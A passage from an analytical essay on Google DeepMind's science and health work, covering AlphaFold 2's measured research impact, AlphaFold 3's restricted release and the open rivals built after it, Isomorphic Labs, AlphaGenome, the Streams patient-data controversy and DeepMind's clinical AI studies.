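The most detailed estimate of what AlphaFold 2 did for researchers comes from Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*. They work at the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group linked to the British charity Nesta and the Barcelona School of Economics. They assembled about 5 million publications and linked them to patents, clinical articles and entries in the Protein Data Bank. Starting from three core AlphaFold papers, they found 40,808 papers that cited at least one directly and 639,458 connected only through other papers.

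They then compared researchers who cited AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists. Simply comparing the two groups' output would be misleading, because the most productive scientists may be the first to try new tools. The study therefore matched people with similar locations, fields and publication records, and looked at how their output changed:

effect = (adopters' change after first citing AlphaFold 2) − (similar non-adopters' change over the same period)

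Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also made this calculation for researchers who cited other leading advances of the time, which they divided into AI methods, protein-prediction methods without AI, and other structural biology. If AlphaFold 2's adopters did better only because ambitious scientists adopt new methods, adopters of the other advances should have shown similar gains.

The main results for AlphaFold 2 were:

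| Outcome | Individual researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank | +45.3% | +26.8% |
| First-ever structures of a protein | +48.8% | +44.3% |
| Papers published | +2.5% | +5.1% |
| Citations received | +8.1% | +10.4% |
| Probability of disease-related work | +9.3% | +5.0% |
| Citations in patents | +22.6% | +34.2% |
| Citations in clinical articles | no clear effect | no clear effect |

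AlphaFold 2 stands out most in the first two rows. The other advances had little or no effect on the structures that researchers deposited. Researchers who adopted AlphaFold 2 also worked on more unusual proteins, although their experimental structures were less sharp, perhaps because such proteins are harder to study. The gains in publications and patents were similar to those for other advances. In a later article, the Innovation Growth Lab called the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

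The comparison with other advances is useful, but it doesn't remove self-selection. A crystallographer about to finish several structures has a good reason to use AlphaFold 2, and so to cite it, at that time. The deposits that follow would then count as an effect of AlphaFold 2 even if some would have happened anyway. Even after matching, the laboratories that used AlphaFold 2 were already depositing more structures than the comparison group before they used it. The paper says that it can't establish strict causal links.

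The counts of linked papers are weaker evidence than the comparisons. About 94% of the linked papers don't cite AlphaFold's core papers, and some may have relied on it very little. The totals also vary across the study's own documents, from almost 500,000 to about 681,000 for linked papers, and from 218,000 to 270,000 for papers that used AlphaFold 2 or work based on it in their methods.

Google DeepMind supported the study. Innovation Growth Lab says on its project page, *AI in Science*, that it kept full control of the method, analysis and report. That is easier to believe because several of the published results are unfavorable to AlphaFold 2. But a company chooses which of its projects to have studied, and AlphaFold 2 was Google DeepMind's most successful.

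### Evidence from proteins instead of people

Scientists who choose to use AlphaFold 2 may differ from those who don't, so Hill and Stein compared proteins instead of scientists. Some proteins already had an experimental structure in 2021, so a prediction added little. For most others, the database provided a structure for the first time. If AlphaFold 2 helped research, the number of papers about the second group should have grown faster than the number about the first.

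The study followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and left out papers that only reported a structure. Basic research on previously unsolved proteins grew by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had structures, with the largest effects towards the end of the period. The new papers on the previously unsolved proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold. Proteins that already had structures were far more heavily studied, so the comparison assumes that research on both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. That is a strong assumption, but it doesn't depend on which scientists adopted AlphaFold.

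They found no similar increase in early drug research, which they measured by counting published tests of whether a small molecule affects a given protein. The estimates were noisy, and drug companies keep many such tests secret, so an effect could have gone unnoticed. It may also be too early to see one, because biologists usually need to understand what a protein does in a disease before anyone looks for a drug that acts on it.

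Scientists deposited experimental structures at about the same rate after July 2021 as before, or slightly faster, so AlphaFold 2 didn't replace laboratory work. A 45% gain for adopters is hard to reconcile with that rate unless adopters were a small share of the field or would have deposited many of those structures anyway. But AlphaFold 2 did change how scientists worked. Crystallographers can interpret their X-ray data more easily if they start from a similar known structure. Among proteins with no known relative, the share solved this way rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. By early 2024, more than half of the structures solved this way for proteins without a close known relative started from an AlphaFold prediction.

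Researchers disagree about which scientists benefited most. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) found that AlphaFold helped researchers at lower-ranked universities increase their share of papers in top journals. Another study, which Hill and Stein summarise, found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold and that the citation gap between them and others widened.

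### Users and years of work saved

DeepMind's own figures are much larger. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AlphaFold*, an anniversary post published on the same day as the Innovation Growth Lab study, that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries had used the database, including over 1 million users in low- and middle-income countries. EMBL gives the same total but calls them "people", which matters because the database is also open to students and the public. By contrast, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson estimated that about 63,000 researchers had written papers that used AlphaFold 2 directly in their methods.

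A user count shows that many people tried the database, but it gives someone who opened one page the same weight as a laboratory that reorganised its research around the predictions. It also leaves out what users would have done without AlphaFold 2. Some would have used another program, and some would have waited for one. If rivals would have matched AlphaFold 2 by 2024, its benefit is the value of having such predictions about three years earlier.

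According to the same post, determining the 200 million structures by experiment would have taken hundreds of millions of years. The figure seems to come from multiplying 200 million proteins by a year or more each. At $100,000 per structure, those experiments would have cost $20 trillion, nearly a fifth of annual world output. Nobody would have paid for them, so AlphaFold 2 didn't save that time or money. Most of the structures probably get little use. Even in Hill and Stein's sample, drawn from a list of especially important proteins, only 14% appeared in any paper outside structural biology between 2017 and 2024.

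DeepMind's post also reported the Innovation Growth Lab's results selectively. DeepMind mentioned that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article, but not that researchers and laboratories saw no such gain. It claimed that over 30% of AlphaFold-related research aimed to understand disease, without explaining how it counted. Using the standard subject labels for medical papers, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson put the share at 9.4% for papers that cite AlphaFold 2 directly and 14.8% for the rest, compared with about 24% for structural biology overall.

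### What AlphaFold 2 can't do

John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in 2020 that the structure problem was largely solved, but he told Scientific American in 2026 that this did not cover many of the questions biologists care about. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to them. AlphaFold 2 usually gives only the shape most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, but an experimenter can study a protein while it is attached to a drug or another protein, or at a particular acidity.

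AlphaFold 2 is also much less accurate when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, because it has less evolutionary evidence. It does poorly on parts of proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other kinds of protein. The confidence scores help users spot such failures but don't catch all of them. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with about 100 experimental structures in 2024 and estimated that around 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold 2 had placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. Such an error could mislead a chemist designing a drug to fit a small pocket in a protein, so laboratories still check important predictions by experiment.

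## AlphaFold 3, AlphaGenome and Isomorphic Labs

Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design subsidiary, helped develop the model and could make money from it. Scientists from both organisations wrote the paper. DeepMind had eventually let anyone, including drug companies, use all of AlphaFold 2. It released AlphaFold 3 in stages, and companies still may not use the model weights.

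### What AlphaFold 3 added

Most drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a protein. A chemist who can see how a candidate drug sits in the protein has a better idea of which atoms to change. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins but doesn't show drugs attached to them. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including molecules that nobody has made yet. There may be around 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Demis Hassabis, and how AI just might wrangle our molecular universe*. Chemists can make and test only a tiny fraction of them, so a program that could reject poor candidates would save a lot of laboratory work.

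*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model works. The user enters the sequences of any proteins, DNA or RNA, and a line of text giving the atoms and bonds of each small molecule. Like AlphaFold 2, the network builds a table of how each pair of pieces relates in space. A piece can be a whole amino acid or a single atom of a drug. The network relies less than AlphaFold 2 did on alignments of related sequences, which suits drugs because they have no evolutionary relatives.

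The largest change from AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3 is in how the network places atoms. AlphaFold 2 moved amino acids as rigid pieces, a method that doesn't extend easily to other kinds of molecule. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, a technique common in image generators. During training, the developers randomly shifted the atoms of known structures, and the network learned to recover their true positions. It learned local chemistry, such as bond lengths, from small shifts and the overall shape from large ones. To make a prediction, the network starts with randomly placed atoms and corrects their positions step by step.

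Abramson and colleagues tested the model on PoseBusters, a set of 428 experimental structures of proteins with a small molecule attached. They used a version trained only on older structures. They lined up the predicted and real binding sites, then calculated the error in the small molecule's position much as in the tests of AlphaFold 2. A prediction counted as correct if the error was below 2 Å.

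AlphaFold 3 was correct for about 76% of the structures. AutoDock Vina, a widely used conventional program, was correct for about 52%, even though it was given the protein's experimental structure and AlphaFold 3 was given only the sequence. The developers ran this test themselves on published structures, so it is weaker evidence than AlphaFold 2's result in a blind contest. The test set also included proteins similar to some in the training data.

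The model makes some errors that matter for drug design. It got the handedness of a molecule wrong in 4.4% of the PoseBusters predictions, and a drug's mirror image can have different effects in the body. Like AlphaFold 2, it tends to predict one fixed shape. Cereblon, the protein that thalidomide attaches to, is open on its own and closes around a drug, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases. For antibodies, accuracy kept improving as the developers ran the model more times, up to 1,000, and picked the prediction with the highest confidence.

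### A paper without code

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024. It included pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that a computer can't run, but not the code or the weights. Researchers could use a free website, AlphaFold Server, for non-commercial work. It allowed ten predictions a day, which meant repeating a prediction 1,000 times would have taken 100 days. It also offered only a fixed set of small molecules, so outsiders couldn't test the model on new drug candidates.

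Within an hour, structural biologists were emailing each other to complain that they couldn't check the claims, Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco told GEN, a biotechnology magazine. She and nine colleagues wrote to *Nature*, objecting in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* that the server's limits prevented proper testing and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The group accepted that companies may profit from their inventions. But they thought a company that wanted the standing of a journal publication should let others reproduce its results, and that the AlphaFold 3 paper disclosed only enough for an announcement on a company website.

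More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter. After about 500 had signed, AlphaFold 3's developers promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months.

According to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein* (2024), *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision to publish, saying the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code and considers biosecurity and ethical problems among other factors. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's scientific research, gave a commercial reason, saying the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to develop drugs, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). An essay published by ASBMB, the American biochemists' society, questioned the biosecurity explanation.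 Kohli's reason fits the terms of access better, because they excluded drug companies however trustworthy they were. Biosecurity could still have influenced the limit on small molecules, since a model that predicts how drugs bind can also predict how poisons bind.

Google DeepMind released the code and weights on 11 November 2024, just within the promised six months. Later that month, *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) put a link to the code in the scientific record. The release lets people run the model but doesn't include the training code.

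The weights come with strict conditions, which the request form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, summarises:

- Only universities, non-profit bodies, government bodies and similar organisations may have them, and Google decides on each request.
- Recipients may not pass them on to another organisation. Each copy contains an identifier linked to the request.
- Nobody may use the weights or the predictions for commercial work, including academic research on behalf of a company.
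- Nobody may use the predictions to train a similar model.

The code was also limited to non-commercial use at first. By June 2026, Google DeepMind's online repository, *AlphaFold 3*, listed the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. A company can now run the code if it trains its own weights, but training them is most of the work. The server's limit had risen to 30 predictions a day by 2025, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*.

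### Independent versions

AlphaFold 3's developers trained it entirely on public data, and the pseudocode described their method in detail. Other groups could therefore build similar models without Google's permission, and several did:

- Chai-1 came from the American start-up Chai Discovery in September 2024, two months before Google DeepMind released its weights. Its developers reported 77% on PoseBusters, against AlphaFold 3's 76%. Companies could use it through a website from the start.
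- Boltz-1 came from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 2024. They released the code and weights for any use, including commercial use. Boltz-2, from June 2025, also predicts how strongly a drug binds. Its developers found that it still trailed AlphaFold 3 on antibodies.
- Protenix came from the Chinese company ByteDance, which also allows commercial use. In early 2026 its developers reported that a new version outperformed AlphaFold 3 on several tests, with the same cut-off date for training data and a model of similar size.
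- OpenFold3 came from a consortium of universities and companies, which released a preview for any use in October 2025. The preview didn't yet match AlphaFold 3 on every kind of molecule.

Most of these comparisons come from the models' own developers, who choose the tests. In a more independent study in 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues at the University of Basel tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix on about 2,600 structures newer than the training data. All four did much worse when the drug and its binding site were unlike anything they had trained on. That is a serious limitation for drug companies, which often look for new kinds of molecule.

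Within about six months, independent versions were close enough to AlphaFold 3 to serve as free substitutes for drug companies that couldn't get its weights. John Moult of CASP said in 2026 that the end of DeepMind's AlphaFold team would do little harm because others were continuing the work, according to Scientific American. But the groups that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 could have spent that time on something new.

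### Isomorphic Labs' contracts, funding and drugs

Isomorphic earns money from drug companies that pay it to design molecules, and it also develops drugs of its own. It signed its first two large contracts in January 2024, four months before the AlphaFold 3 paper:

| Partner | Paid at signing | Possible later payments |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | $45 million | up to $1.7 billion |
| Novartis | $37.5 million | up to $1.2 billion |

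The partners committed $82.5 million at signing. The rest of the nearly $3 billion reported in headlines depends on molecules reaching agreed stages of development, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Novartis extended its contract in February 2025 to cover up to three more projects. In November 2026 Isomorphic announced a research collaboration with MSD, the American company also known as Merck, according to TrustList's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5 billion Series C to scale its AI drug*.

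Hassabis said the partners also supply data, which Isomorphic uses alongside public data, data it can buy and results from its own experiments (Garfinkle, 2025, *Demis Hassabis on Isomorphic’s $600 million raise, AI, and healthcare’s future*). Outsiders could copy AlphaFold 3's approach because its training data were public, but they can't do that with a model trained on drug companies' private results.

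Alphabet was Isomorphic's only funder until March 2025, when the company raised $600 million in a round led by the American venture-capital firm Thrive Capital. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November, for a total of $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Alphabet invested again in the November round. Other investors included Singapore's state investment company and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund, so some public money now supports research that Isomorphic keeps private.

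No Isomorphic drug had entered human trials by then. Hassabis said in January 2025 that he hoped for a trial by the end of that year. In its announcement of the November 2026 round, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported "positive preclinical results" for its own cancer and immunology projects and for work with partners. Preclinical results come from laboratory and animal tests. The announcement gave no data and no date for a first trial.

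Isomorphic's main technical asset is a set of models called IsoDDE, short for Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, which it announced in February 2026. The company reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test with unfamiliar proteins and drugs. If so, IsoDDE has reduced the weakness that the Basel group found. But Isomorphic didn't release the code or weights, or explain the method well enough for others to copy it. Scientific American reported in *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* that developers of open models don't know how to get similar results.

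IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a drug binds, which AlphaFold 3 doesn't do. Chemists measure this with the dissociation constant, K, the concentration of free drug at which half of the protein molecules have a drug attached. A smaller K means tighter binding. It depends on the energy of binding, ΔG:

ΔG = RT × ln K

Here R is a physical constant, T is the temperature and ln is the natural logarithm. At body temperature, changing ΔG by 1.4 kilocalories per mole changes K tenfold. That is about the energy of one weak hydrogen bond, so a small error in the predicted energy can make a poor candidate look like a good one. A company that can predict ΔG reliably needs to make and test far fewer molecules.

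### AlphaGenome and the Atlas

AlphaGenome is an AI model that predicts how changing one letter of DNA affects when and where genes are active. Only about 2% of human DNA contains instructions for proteins, and much of the rest helps control this activity. Google DeepMind introduced the model in 2025 and published the paper on it in *Nature* in January 2026.

On 8 September 2026 Google DeepMind released the AlphaGenome Atlas, a database of predictions for every possible single-letter change to human DNA. There are about 9 billion such changes, because human DNA has about 3 billion positions and the letter at each one can change into three others. The Atlas is more than 30 times the size of the AlphaFold database, according to the company's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026).

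Each change has an average of about 27,000 predictions, so the developers also combined them into one impact score. A score of 10 puts a change among the most damaging 10%, and a score of 30 puts it among the top 0.1%:

share of changes with at least this score = 10^(−score ÷ 10)

That still leaves about 9 million changes with a score of 30 or more. The score can help doctors and researchers decide which of a patient's genetic differences to investigate first. Kahn (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion* that, in a test on solved cases of rare disease, ranking each patient's changes by this score placed the true cause in the top 50 in 29.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for an older method.

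The Atlas also helped with an unsolved case of severe childhood epilepsy by pointing researchers to a genetic change that lengthens a protein made in the brain. Laboratory experiments confirmed the prediction. Earlier blood tests had been inconclusive because blood cells hardly use that part of the gene. The results are promising, but the top-50 list missed the true cause in about 70% of the solved cases. Google DeepMind's genomics lead said the predictions are generally less accurate than AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure.

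Universities can use the Atlas for free. Companies can't use it yet, though Google DeepMind said it would "soon" sell access through Google Cloud. Kohli said that Isomorphic would need a commercial licence too. If Isomorphic pays the same price as its competitors, the arrangement will be more even-handed than the one for AlphaFold 3, but Kohli didn't give the terms. Any payment from Isomorphic would go from one Alphabet company to another, so a high price would cost the group less than it would cost an outside firm.

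The AlphaGenome model itself has similar terms. Under Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), anyone may use the code, but the weights are free only for non-commercial work. Universities may share the weights with one another, which AlphaFold 3's terms forbid. Companies can pay to use the model through Google Cloud, whereas Google's published terms for AlphaFold 3 offer them no paid licence. Google can change AlphaGenome's terms or withdraw the model, so a laboratory that builds its research around it has no guarantee of continued access.

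### Does restricted release pay for more research?

The main economic defence of these restrictions is that they increase appropriability, and that the extra income pays for research that wouldn't otherwise happen. A restriction benefits society overall if

value of the extra research it pays for > value of the outside research it prevents or delays

The extra research includes new drugs, which would help patients even if Isomorphic never published how it designed them.

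For AlphaFold 3, both amounts were probably modest. Academics waited six months for the code, and companies had good substitutes by about the same time, so the restriction can't have brought in much income after that. Isomorphic raised 92% of its $7.7 billion in 2026, when any competitor could use Boltz-2 for free, so investors were presumably paying for IsoDDE, the drug projects and the staff. The Lilly and Novartis deals are better evidence for the defence. Both companies signed before AlphaFold 3 was public, and early access to it may have helped attract them. But that supports delaying a release, not barring companies from using the weights more than two years later.

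IsoDDE is a better test, because nobody outside Isomorphic has publicly matched it. Isomorphic can patent the drugs it designs, so it could earn money without keeping the model secret. But it would lose its head start if it released the model, since a competitor might use it to find and patent a good molecule first. Secrecy could therefore benefit Isomorphic a great deal, but it could also greatly hinder other researchers. Nobody can say which effect is larger until some of the drugs have gone through trials.

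Even if secrecy does raise money, the money doesn't have to pay for public-benefit science. Isomorphic said it would spend the $5 billion on its models, its drug candidates and preparations for trials, and it did not commit to releasing anything. Google DeepMind has broken up the AlphaFold team and some of its members have moved to Isomorphic, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Alphabet also didn't need outside investors to fund the research, since the full $7.7 billion is about 6% of its operating profit for 2025. Outside money spreads the risk, but it also brings in shareholders who expect a return and have no reason to favour open release.

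The planned terms for the Atlas are easier to defend. Charging companies while giving academics free access raises some income and excludes fewer users than a single price for everyone. It could still exclude small biotechnology firms, depending on the price, and it complicates joint research between universities and companies. Google DeepMind hasn't said whether it will reinvest the income in genomics.

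A restricted release is also much better for other scientists than no release. Google could have kept AlphaFold 3 entirely secret, as some commenters on Retraction Watch's article pointed out. The paper and its pseudocode gave other groups a detailed design to copy, which may have benefited them more than the weights did. IsoDDE has given them much less to work with.

### Who can use what

| Release | Date | Who can use it | Permitted uses |
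|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 database | July 2021 | Anyone | Any use, with credit |
| AlphaFold 3 paper and pseudocode | May 2024 | Anyone | Studying the method and building similar models |
| AlphaFold Server | May 2024 | Non-commercial users | A limited number of predictions a day, with a limited choice of small molecules |
| AlphaFold 3 code | November 2024 | Anyone | Non-commercial at first; any use by June 2026 |
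| AlphaFold 3 weights | November 2024 | Non-commercial organisations that Google approves | Non-commercial research |
| AlphaGenome weights | January 2026 | Non-commercial users; companies through Google Cloud | Non-commercial research for free; commercial use for a fee |
| IsoDDE | Announced February 2026, not released | Isomorphic Labs | Its own drug projects and those with partners |
| AlphaGenome Atlas | September 2026 | Non-commercial users; companies "soon" | Non-commercial research for free; commercial use under a planned licence |

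## Streams and DeepMind's medical research

Unlike AlphaFold, which DeepMind trained on data that scientists had already made public, medical software often needs patients' confidential records. DeepMind opened a health division in February 2016, while Alphabet was still covering DeepMind's losses. The division's first product was Streams, a phone app for hospital staff. DeepMind developed it with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and charged the trust little or nothing for it.

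### How Streams worked

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Its causes include infection, dehydration and some medicines. It affects up to 15% of adults admitted to British hospitals and costs the NHS in England more than £1 billion a year, according to *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019). Doctors look for it by measuring creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys stop clearing it. Before Streams, Royal Free doctors usually read these results in batches at the end of the working day, and laboratory staff telephoned the wards about worrying ones.

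Streams checked each result as soon as the laboratory released it. It contained no AI. It applied a formula that NHS England had already told hospital laboratories to use:

ratio = latest creatinine ÷ the patient's usual creatinine

A patient's usual level is the lowest result from the past week or, if there isn't one, the median result from the past year. A new result at least 1.5 times the usual level sets off an alert, and a ratio of 3 or more indicates the most severe stage. For example, a patient with a usual level of 80 micromoles per litre and a new result of 130 has a ratio of about 1.6, which is the mildest stage. Streams sent the alert to specialists' iPhones with a graph of earlier results, the patient's medical history and warnings of life-threatening complications, according to *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 2)*.

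### The records of 1.6 million patients

On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free signed an agreement that let DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. The records identified people who had come to the trust for treatment over the previous five years, and nobody had asked them for consent. New Scientist revealed the scale of the agreement in April 2016 and reported that the data would include information about HIV, drug overdoses and abortions.

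The best-known criticism came from *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017), by Julia Powles, a legal scholar at Cambridge, and Hal Hodson, the journalist who had broken the story. British hospitals can share records without asking the patient when the purpose is that patient's own care. Powles and Hodson objected that most of the 1.6 million people whose records were shared would never need treatment for kidney injury, so DeepMind had no part in their care. They also thought the public knew far too little about a deal that gave a private company such valuable data.

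DeepMind and the Royal Free replied that the article contained factual errors and that hospitals commonly let software suppliers process records. They said DeepMind acted only on the trust's instructions, and that any patient who came into hospital might develop kidney injury. That is a reasonable case for giving a working app the records of everyone in hospital, but a weaker one for the 2015 transfer, because nobody was yet using Streams to treat patients. The formula also needs only a year of creatinine results, although a doctor responding to an alert would want a longer history.

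In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, ruled against the Royal Free. The trust had supplied the records for safety tests of the app without adequately informing patients, and had breached at least four of the law's principles, according to HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017). The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000, SecurityWeek reported. Instead it told the trust to establish a legal basis for the project, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. It required nothing of DeepMind, because the hospital was legally responsible as the "data controller", the organisation that decides how to use the data. DeepMind still admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the rules and designed Streams for doctors and nurses without involving patients enough.

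Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone in the records. He dropped a claim under data protection law after the Supreme Court rejected a similar mass claim in Lloyd v Google. He then claimed misuse of private information, which *Prismall in the Court of Appeal* (2024), a post on the information law blog Panopticon, describes as the main attempt to get round that ruling. The High Court struck out this claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2024.

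In this kind of lawsuit one person represents a whole group, so the claim fails if the person with the weakest case would lose. According to Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action*, the Court of Appeal held that some of the 1.6 million people had no realistic prospect of showing both that they could reasonably expect privacy and that the intrusion was more than trivial. The courts therefore never decided whether DeepMind had misused any particular patient's records, and the case brought patients no compensation.

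### Whether Streams helped patients

Researchers from University College London, the Royal Free and DeepMind evaluated Streams over 18 weeks in 2017. A team of 47 specialist doctors and nurses shared six iPhones at the Royal Free Hospital. The results were compared with earlier months and with Barnet Hospital, which belongs to the same trust but didn't have the app. Several of the researchers worked for DeepMind, though an independent committee reviewed the analyses.

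Staff recognised kidney injury more reliably with Streams. In a sample of emergency patients, they missed 33 of 266 cases (12.4%) before the app was introduced and 8 of 242 (3.3%) afterwards. The median time they took to stop or adjust medicines that can harm the kidneys fell from 208 minutes to 145. A specialist typically looked at an alert within 11.5 minutes. These figures come only from the Royal Free, so other changes at the hospital could explain part of the improvement.

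The main question was whether more patients recovered, defined as creatinine returning to within 120% of its usual level before the patient went home. Connell and colleagues found no sudden change in recovery among emergency patients when Streams was introduced. The odds of recovery were 1.03 times what they were before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.87. Connell, Raine and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)*, studied patients who developed kidney injury after admission and found a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.58 to 1.71. These intervals are wide, so the evaluation may have been too small to detect a substantial benefit or harm. Creatinine can take hours or days to rise after the kidneys are damaged, so even an instant alert may come too late.

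The average cost of admitting a patient in this second group did fall:

| Hospital | May–September 2016 | May–September 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Free (Streams) | £12,177 | £9,853 | −£2,323 |
| Barnet (no Streams) | £7,508 | £7,307 | −£201 |

The difference between the two changes, before rounding, is £2,123 per admission (confidence interval £222 to £4,024), excluding the cost of the technology. The researchers couldn't trace the saving to any particular item, such as operations or blood tests, and these patients' stays had become longer at both hospitals. The saving may be real, but a larger study at several hospitals would be needed to confirm it.

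### The move to Google

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, which was building a health division. DeepMind had said in 2016 that it operated independently of Google and that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. Powles accused it of breaking that promise. DeepMind answered that the move didn't change the hospitals' control of the data. The move ended the panel of outside reviewers that DeepMind had set up to scrutinise its health work.

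Nobody has shown that Google linked the records to its users' accounts or used them for advertising, so the promise may literally have been kept. But people had reason to trust it largely because DeepMind presented itself as separate from Google, and Alphabet could end that separation at any time. DeepMind's founders were trying to negotiate more independence at the time and failed.

Google could take over an NHS trust's contract with DeepMind only if the trust agreed. Most trusts agreed in 2019, but Yeovil District Hospital did not. A contract that gives an outside organisation the right to refuse a change is therefore much stronger protection than a subsidiary's public statement about its parent.

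But contracts don't oblige a company to maintain a product for ever. In August 2021 Google confirmed that it would withdraw Streams, around the time it broke up its health division and spread the staff across other teams. DeepMind had never released the software, so the Royal Free couldn't simply keep running it, whereas a biologist with a copy of AlphaFold 2 can keep using it even if DeepMind stops supporting it.

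### Eye scans and predicting kidney injury

DeepMind's medical researchers also published two of the most prominent early studies of AI in medicine. One, *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw and colleagues, 2018), was a collaboration with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on three-dimensional scans of the retina. A neural network labelled the tissues in each scan, having been trained on 877 scans that specialists had marked by hand. A second network, trained on 14,884 scans, used the resulting map to suggest a diagnosis and how urgently the patient needed to see a specialist.

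The researchers tested the system on 997 patients, and it made the wrong referral decision for 5.5% of them. Eight eye specialists and optometrists judged the same patients from the scans alone, and the best two had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%. When the experts could also see photographs of the eye and clinical notes, as they normally would, the best of them did about as well as the system.

Separating the two networks made it easier to adapt the system to other hospitals' equipment. On scans from a different manufacturer's machine, the original version had an error rate of 46.6%, which would have made its advice dangerous in a hospital using that machine. The researchers retrained only the network that labels tissues, with 152 extra scans, and the error rate fell to 3.4% on 116 patients.

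Moorfields was to have free use of the system for five years if trials succeeded and regulators approved it, but the system never became part of routine care. The hospital kept the database of scans that DeepMind had helped clean and label, and its researchers used it for other studies.

In the kidney study, DeepMind tried to improve on Streams by warning doctors before creatinine rises. *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury* (Tomašev et al., 2019) used the records of 703,782 adults from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans. The neural network processed each patient's record in chronological order and kept updating the probability of kidney injury within the next 48 hours. It predicted 55.8% of all episodes that occurred in hospital and 90.2% of those severe enough to lead to dialysis.

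It also gave two false alerts for every correct one:

share of alerts that are correct = 1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 33%

False alerts may be acceptable if the response is an extra blood test, but less so if a specialist has to visit each patient. Staff who receive too many false alerts may also start to ignore alerts altogether.

Only about 6% of the patients were women. Cao and colleagues (2022) rebuilt a similar model and found that it performed worse for women, both among veterans and at a university hospital in Michigan. Retraining it on the Michigan patients largely corrected the gap there but not among veterans, so the small number of women can't fully explain it. This model didn't reach routine care either. Both studies used old records and scans, and neither tested whether patients did better when doctors had the predictions. The reorganisations between 2018 and 2021 probably made it harder to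 run the trials that would have tested this.

### Breast screening

Work that DeepMind began on mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer, continued at Google Health. McKinney and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, tested a model on past mammograms from 25,856 British and 3,097 American women. They checked its results against later diagnoses and compared them with the original doctors' decisions:

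| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in false alarms (percentage points) | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Reduction in missed cancers (percentage points) | 2.7 | 9.4 |

Two specialists normally read each mammogram in Britain, while one usually does in America, which may partly explain why the gains were smaller in Britain. In a simulation of the British system, the model could have done 88% of the second specialist's work without worsening the results.

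Other scientists complained in *Nature* that Google hadn't released the code or described the method well enough for them to reproduce it. Google said much of the code depended on its internal systems. In 2022 Google licensed the technology to iCAD, an American company that sells mammography software.

Google has also tested its model in working clinics, with Northwestern Medicine in Chicago and with Imperial College London and the NHS. But the strongest evidence that AI helps in breast screening comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to normal screening or to screening with software from another company, the Dutch firm ScreenPoint Medical. Doctors using the software found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. Women may therefore benefit from this kind of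 AI whether or not Google's version succeeds, which lowers the added value of Google's research.

### AMIE

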